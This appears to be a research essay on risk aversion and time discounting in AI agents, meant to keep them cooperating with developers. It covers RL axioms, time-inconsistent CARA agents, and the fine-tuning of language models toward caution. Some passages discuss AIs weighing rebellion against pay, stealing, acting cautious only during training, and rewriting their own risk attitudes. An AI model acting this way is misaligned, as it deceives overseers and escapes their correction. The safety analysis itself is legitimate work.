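Developers can write some of an artificial agent's attitudes into a formula, but they have to train others by example. They can easily write a formula that covers both risk and time, but it is harder to find one that the agent will still follow in twenty years, or to tell whether a trained system has learned the formula.

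### A discount factor from axioms

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. This objective is discounted expected utility with the reward in place of u(c).

Michael Bowling and colleagues gave axioms for this aim in 2023. Four of them are von Neumann and Morgenstern's, applied to whole histories. The fifth concerns a step t that could come before either of two futures, A and B. One lottery gives t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + δ), and otherwise gives B without t. Another lottery is the same except that A and B change places. The agent must be indifferent between the two, which means

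u(t, A) + δ·u(B) = u(t, B) + δ·u(A).

It follows that u(t, A) − δ·u(A) is the same number whichever future A comes after t. If we call this number the reward r(t), then u(t, A) = r(t) + δ·u(A), and applying this equation at every step gives the discounted sum. In 2019 Silviu Pitis derived a more general version, in which the discount factor can depend on the situation and action and can exceed 1.

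These axioms make the agent risk-neutral about its total discounted reward. They therefore exclude an agent that discounts later money by its date and has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) about the total. Pitis's version can include a CARA agent that doesn't discount by date. With utility −e^(−αG) for total earnings G, earning x multiplies the utility of everything that follows by e^(−αx). At α = 0.01 per dollar, earning $100 acts like a discount factor of 0.37, and losing $100 acts like one of 2.7. This factor doesn't change how the agent ranks its later options.

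### Caution that fades with time

Now let the CARA agent discount. If it receives xₜ in year t, it maximises

V = E[−exp(−α·(x₀ + δ·x₁ + δ²·x₂ + …))].

As with the exponential curve over a whole life, the past doesn't affect the agent's choices, but discounting makes it act in year t like a CARA agent with the smaller coefficient αδ^t instead of α. Stratton Jaquette analysed such agents in 1976, and Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel showed in 1987 how to compute their best policies. The method uses a different utility function at every step, so the agent may act differently in the same situation at different times.

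Suppose α = 0.01 per dollar and the agent discounts at 10% a year. In 20 years, someone will toss a coin and pay it $100 or nothing. Viewed from today, the risk-aversion coefficient for that year's money is 0.01/1.1²⁰, or about 0.0015, and the gamble is worth $48 of that year's money. If the agent instead restarts its calculation in year 20 with α = 0.01, the gamble is worth only $38. It will then accept a sure $43 that it had planned to refuse in favour of the gamble.

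A trader can exploit this reversal. If the agent starts with a right to $43 in year 20, it will agree to pay $4 in that year to swap the right for the gamble. Just before the toss, it will pay another $4 to swap back, which leaves it with $35. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) gives a similar example, with uncertain costs and a yearly discount factor of 0.92, in which a decision-maker's preference changes only because time has passed.

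The reversal also affects risk-seekers. An agent that maximises the expected value of e^(0.01G) and discounts at 10% values the same year-20 gamble at $52 when it plans now and at $62 when year 20 arrives. It will plan to take a sure $57 instead, then gamble when the time comes, so a risk-seeker's moderate plans for the distant future are a poor guide to what it will do.

The gap closes as the agent becomes more patient:

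| Discount factor per year | Value of the gamble seen from now | Value when the agent starts again in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.909 (10% discounting) | $48.14 | $37.99 |
| 0.95 | $45.54 | $37.99 |
| 0.99 | $40.05 | $37.99 |
| 0.999 | $38.21 | $37.99 |
| 1 | $37.99 | $37.99 |

Making the agent more patient only delays the problem, unless δ is exactly 1. At δ = 0.999, the gap is 22 cents for a gamble 20 years away, but more than $7 for one a thousand years away.

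### Does the definition of wealth help?

Forethought's definition of wealth already includes the discounted value of future payments, but whether this avoids the reversal depends on which date counts as the present. If the present moves forward with the AI, the AI applies α = 0.01 afresh each year and abandons its earlier plans. If the present stays fixed at the AI's start date, the AI's plans are consistent but it becomes less cautious over time. Forethought's training formulas use a fixed date, since they discount everything from the start of an episode.

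If the AI discounts payments back to a fixed date, the price of its cooperation rises over time. An AI that would cooperate today for $394 would want about $2,650 in year 20 and $5.4 million in year 100, given the same chances of payment and of successful rebellion. A developer who could invest at 10% a year would be no worse off, but a small constant wage would not keep the AI cooperating forever.

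Another solution is recursive utility, which adjusts for risk one period at a time. For a CARA agent it takes the form

Vₜ = xₜ + δ·CE(Vₜ₊₁), where CE(V) = −(1/α)·ln E[e^(−αV)].

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this a nested risk measure. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) points out that this measure guarantees an optimal policy that is the same at every date, while the non-recursive method may produce plans that the agent won't carry out. But like the Epstein-Zin agent, a nested agent cares about when it learns the result of a gamble. If the payment comes in year 20, the agent values the gamble at $38 of that year's money when the coin is tossed that year, and at $48 when the coin is tossed today. The second value is higher because discounting has already shrunk the stakes when the agent adjusts for risk.

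| How the agent combines α and δ | Gamble seen from now | Gamble just before the toss in year 20 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts from a fixed date | $48 | $48 | Its caution fades |
| Starts again every year | $48 | $38 | It abandons its plans |
| Nested | $38 | $38 | It will pay for early news |

With δ = 1, all three methods give the same answer and none of the drawbacks arises. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), an overview of the field, notes that a risk measure applied to the whole discounted sum is somewhat easier to interpret than a nested one. This matters to a designer who has to explain the agent's preferences. The designer can describe an agent of the first kind as risk-averse about its total discounted income, but few people could say what an agent with a nested measure is risk-averse about.

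### What an algorithm can optimise exactly

Most planning algorithms rely on dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, using the value of each possible next situation to choose the best current action. This saves a lot of computation but works only for some attitudes to risk. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) ask which attitudes it can handle exactly, given a finite number of steps and an agent that doesn't discount.

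They show that the agent's risk attitude must meet two conditions. It must satisfy the independence axiom, which together with continuity means that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function. Adding a sure amount to both options must also not reverse the agent's preference between them, because dynamic programming chooses actions without taking into account the reward already collected. Only linear and exponential utility functions meet both conditions, so the agent can be risk-neutral, or have constant risk aversion or constant risk-seeking of any strength.

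The result holds even for distributional reinforcement learning, where the algorithm tracks the probability of every possible total. It rules out attitudes based on quantiles, such as maximising the median. An algorithm can optimise some other attitudes by treating the reward collected so far as part of the situation, but this takes much more computation. Without discounting, an exponential agent also has a policy that remains best from every later situation. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that this is generally untrue of other risk measures.

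With discounting, the agent's ranking must stay the same when every outcome is multiplied by δ, as well as when a sure amount is added. Exponential utility does not meet the first condition, as the $48 and $38 valuations illustrate, so only linear utility is left. An agent that discounts its rewards and uses the same utility function at every step must therefore be risk-neutral about their total if dynamic programming is to find its best policy exactly.

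This constraint is joint because a discount factor below 1 and a curved utility function are each acceptable alone but not together. However, it comes from a method of computation, and it rules out mild caution as well as extreme risk-seeking. Designers can also avoid it by changing the utility function from step to step or by using a nested measure.

### A cap on the pair

A designer worried only about patient risk-seekers could rule them out directly. Suppose the reward in each period lies between 0 and 1, so the discounted total G is at most 1/(1 − δ), and the agent maximises the expected value of e^(aG). The designer could then require that a not exceed 1 − δ. This resembles the limit that stochastic impatience places on risk-seekers, and it would be stricter for more patient agents.

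At the cap, the agent would need at least a 38% chance of the best possible total to give up a guaranteed half of it. An agent with a = 0.1 and δ = 0.99 exceeds the cap. It values a policy with a 1 in 22,000 chance of the best total, and otherwise nothing, as much as a guaranteed total of about 7. At δ = 0.999, it would value a chance of about 1 in 10⁴³ that highly. Nobody could accurately train such an agent from experience, because the outcomes that dominate its calculation would never occur.

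The rule is easy to state but also easy to get around, because it assumes that the reward fairly measures what the designer cares about. If the reward in each period is the square of the agent's money, the agent can be risk-seeking about money even with a = 0. The designer would have to limit the curvature of the reward as well as a and δ. The rule also allows a risk-neutral agent to gamble everything on a sufficiently large prize.

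A joint rule also requires a precise value of the discount factor δ. For a risk-neutral agent with finitely many situations and actions, one policy is optimal for every δ close enough to 1, so a designer needn't decide between 0.999 and 0.9999 if both are close enough. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) warns that there may be no such policy for a risk-averse agent. A designer who wants a cautious agent to be as patient as possible may therefore have to choose an exact value of δ.

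### Training caution into language models

A language model has no setting for α or δ. Developers can only train it on examples and see how it chooses. They cannot train it on real attempts to take over the world, so the caution it learns from small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, by Kristina Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests whether risk aversion learned from low-stakes choices carries over to choices with astronomically high stakes. The study uses Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The test options include one called "Cooperate", which a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would choose.

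| Training method | What the model learned from | "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.45% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 worked answers | about 65% |
| Tie training | The same, but with 300 questions in which two or three options tie for best | about 67% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 600 pairs that prefer the CARA answer to the one with the highest expected value | about 46% |

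The learned caution carried over at least partially across 98 orders of magnitude, and in part to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money. The training did little harm to the model's general knowledge. The researchers found similar effects in other Qwen models and in Gemma and Llama models. Activation steering, which adds a pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs, worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama.

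A rise from 2% to 67% is impressive, but the model still failed to choose the cooperative option a third of the time. If an AI had ten separate opportunities to rebel and chose this unreliably each time, it would have less than a 2% chance of cooperating in all ten. The real figure could be higher or lower if its mistakes cluster on certain kinds of question.

High-stakes questions also reveal little about how cautious a model is. In one test item, the model has $70,000. One option has a 14% chance of losing it all and otherwise wins $28,000. The other has a 22% chance of losing it all and otherwise wins $890,000. An agent with α = 0.01 chooses the first option because, at these stakes, its choice depends almost entirely on the probability of the loss. A model that had learned only to avoid the more likely loss would give the same answer. To detect excessive caution, the researchers included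 other questions in which the safest option is wrong.

### Describing a character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on a description instead of worked answers. Their short first-person "constitution" describes the model as risk-averse about resources but not timid, and gives the CARA formula with α = 0.01. A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt acted as the teacher. The model being trained answered open-ended questions about money, computing, charity and other matters, and learned to answer more as the teacher would.

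Two Qwen and two Gemma models were trained with twelve versions of the constitution. Statements about what the model is like worked better than instructions for specific situations, and adding more worked examples usually made the results worse. The Gemma models learned the character much more readily than the Qwen models.

The researchers also tested questions in which the model had to act through a software tool, work with words such as "likely" instead of numerical probabilities, or divide a budget instead of picking from a list. The best version of each Qwen model made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked answers. For the Gemma models, training on worked answers did as well or better. Without a list of options, models trained on worked answers often put the whole budget into the gamble. But the largest Gemma model trained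 on the character was too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of caution.

The training also increased the preference for smaller immediate rewards over larger later ones on all four models, which was its largest consistent side effect. This matters for any joint rule because a formula lets a designer set α and δ separately, but training intended to change an attitude to risk apparently changed an attitude to time as well.

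The shift has other possible explanations. Dhoot and colleagues report it relative to the untrained models, so part of it might come from the training method rather than from the cautious character. A cautious model may also prefer the immediate reward because it doubts that the later one will arrive, in which case the test partly measures caution. If the impatience is real, it could undermine the deals that caution is supposed to make possible, because an impatient AI demands more for work that people can't pay for until years later.

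### Measuring both attitudes

Developers need to know what attitudes a model has before they can enforce a rule about them. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that larger language models' rankings of lotteries fit expected utility more closely, and that some models' choices between sooner and later money look more like hyperbolic than exponential discounting. Expected utility allows a utility function of any curvature, so following it more closely doesn't make a model safer. Hyperbolic discounting would be a more immediate problem for a joint rule, because a limit on δ can't be applied to an agent that has no single δ.

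*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that models' attitudes to risk are also inconsistent across financial stakes. A company might test a model with $1,000 of investments and then trust it with someone's retirement savings, where it could behave quite differently. The paper notes that we may want an agent's attitude to depend on the stakes, as people's do. Even so, a test with small sums won't show how the model handles large ones.

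A joint test would have to combine risk and time in the same question. A tester could ask a model to choose now between a sure $43 and the coin toss in 20 years, then present the same choice as if the 20 years had passed. The answers would help show whether the model discounts from a fixed date or starts its calculation again, which separate questions about gambles and delays can't reveal.

Some developers may not want a fixed risk attitude. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single model whose risk level users can adjust while it runs. In that paper, risk aversion means avoiding the worst outputs, not being cautious about resources. Changing the setting could make such a model break a joint rule on risk and time, even if the model was safe when its developers tested it.

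### Training with real money

Forethought suggests using real gambles, not only hypothetical questions. In its resource lottery training, developers train the AI to choose between gambles as a CARA agent would, then run the lottery it has chosen and let it spend the winnings, subject to some vetting. They vary the prizes, the probabilities, the AI's starting wealth and the kind of resource.

Small prizes make it hard to tell a risk-averse agent from a risk-neutral one. An agent with α = 0.01 values a coin flip for $10 at $4.88, compared with $5 for a risk-neutral agent, so both take the flip over a sure $4. To tell them apart, the trainers would have to offer a sure sum between $4.88 and $5, or use prizes closer to $100. With α = 0.000001, an equally clear test would need prizes of around $1 million, so a very cautious AI is cheaper to train as well as to pay.

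This method also needs training time that developers could have spent on improving the AI's abilities, and it works only when they know what probabilities the AI assigns to the outcomes. Forethought's other proposal, payment-augmented reinforcement learning, avoids both problems. Developers keep the usual rewards but also pay the AI, choosing each payment so that a unit of reward always gives the AI the same amount of utility.

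Suppose α = 0.01, there is no discounting, and each unit of reward is worth 0.1 units of utility. The first unit of reward earns the AI $10.54, the fifth $18.23 and the ninth $69.31. It can't earn a tenth, because no sum of money would take its utility up to the ceiling of 1. Suppose the AI then has to choose between five units of reward for certain and a coin flip between nine units and none. The flip pays more money on average, $115 compared with $69, but the certain option has the higher expected reward, so the training reinforces the cautious choice. Developers don't need to know what the AI thinks its chances are, because they pay it according to what actually happens.

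The method has no effect on the AI's attitude to risk if the reward takes only two values, one for success and one for failure, because every agent then tries to make success as likely as possible. Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success in such cases, and expects most training environments to have more than two possible rewards.

The payment formula also includes a discount factor for money, so in principle it specifies both attitudes. But at 10% a year, discounting changes the value of money by only about 0.001% over an hour. In an hour-long training episode, an AI that discounts from a fixed date would behave almost exactly like one that restarts its calculation every year. The two would get the same rewards in training but behave very differently decades later.

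Forethought says that CARA is easy to reward accurately, because the trainer doesn't need to know how rich the AI is or what other risks it faces. This is an advantage over other kinds of risk aversion. But for payments far in the future, the trainer would need to know which date the AI discounts from.

### Irrational or only unsafe?

A designer can forbid a pair of attitudes to risk and time without showing that it is irrational, as long as the pair is dangerous in a powerful agent and another pair would be adequate. Forethought takes this approach to caution. It admits that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe seems unwise, but recommends this preference because it would make AIs safer.

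An intelligent agent might not drop a dangerous pair of attitudes to risk and time without a rule requiring it to. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. This orthogonality thesis resembles Hume's view that reason doesn't choose our ends. Under expected utility theory, both the curvature of the utility function and the discount factor are part of what an agent wants. If Bostrom is right, an agent could be brilliant, patient and extremely risk-seeking, and becoming more intelligent wouldn't make it more moderate.

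Someone who agrees with Sidgwick that pure time preference is a mistake might expect an intelligent agent to notice the mistake and stop discounting. That expectation also assumes that noticing the mistake would change what the agent wants, which a follower of Hume would deny. An agent that did stop discounting would be more patient but just as risk-seeking, so this would not address the worry about patient risk-seekers.

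The thesis applies less clearly to Buchak's risk function, which is a way of combining outcomes rather than a view about how good they are. An agent with such a function can lose money by changing its mind between trades, so it may have a practical reason to revise the function as it becomes more capable. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible, not which ones training will produce.

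Forethought conjectures that if an AI is risk-neutral about money because it wants as many paperclips as possible, training it to be cautious about money has to change its goal, its beliefs or its basic rationality. An AI with false beliefs or poor reasoning would do badly in the rest of its training, so Forethought expects the goal to change.

An AI that understood its situation might instead keep its goal and act cautiously only while its developers were training it. Forethought recognises this danger and hopes that AIs will become cautious before they are capable of such deception. It cites an experiment in which a single training pass over 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as cautious. But if caution is this easy to instil, someone else may be able to remove it just as easily.

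### Would the agent keep its attitudes?

A capable agent might reconsider any attitude its designers gave it, but Forethought argues that it would have no reason to abandon constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). A CARA agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work on it. It also stays risk-averse when it faces gambles repeatedly or when many copies of it face them, whereas copies with other kinds of risk aversion might all agree to act as if they were risk-neutral.

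This is a good argument for an agent that doesn't discount. An agent that discounts and applies α afresh each year is vulnerable to the trade that turned $43 into $35. It would now prefer its later self to use the smaller coefficient αδ^t. If it could rewrite itself, it would make itself almost risk-neutral about money in the distant future, which is what its designers wanted to prevent. By the same reasoning, a risk-seeker would make its later self gamble less.

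CARA also has a defect of its own, because its utility has no lower bound. Suppose someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and an agent with α = 0.01 loses $69.31 for every flip. The average loss is only $139. But each extra flip is half as likely as the one before and doubles the disutility, so the expected utility is minus infinity. The agent would rather lose any fixed sum, however large, than play. Limiting how much the agent can lose would make the expected utility finite, but without such a limit it is hard to agree that CARA has "none of the usual defects".

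An agent can also become more or less cautious about money without any change in what it ultimately values. Suppose it ultimately values paperclips, with α = 0.01 per paperclip, and each one costs a dollar. If the price falls to 10 cents, its coefficient for money rises to 0.1 per dollar, and it becomes cautious enough to steal $10 instead of cooperating for $394. Developers who set its pay according to its old coefficient would have to notice the change in price.

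Where Forethought's argument succeeds, it applies to risk-seeking agents as well as cautious ones. A risk-seeking agent with utility e^(αw) satisfies the same axioms as long as its expected utilities are finite, and repetition doesn't moderate its attitude to risk either. If coherence is enough to make an attitude last, an extremely risk-seeking agent that doesn't discount would have as little reason to change as a cautious one. Developers who created such an agent by accident couldn't count on it to correct itself.
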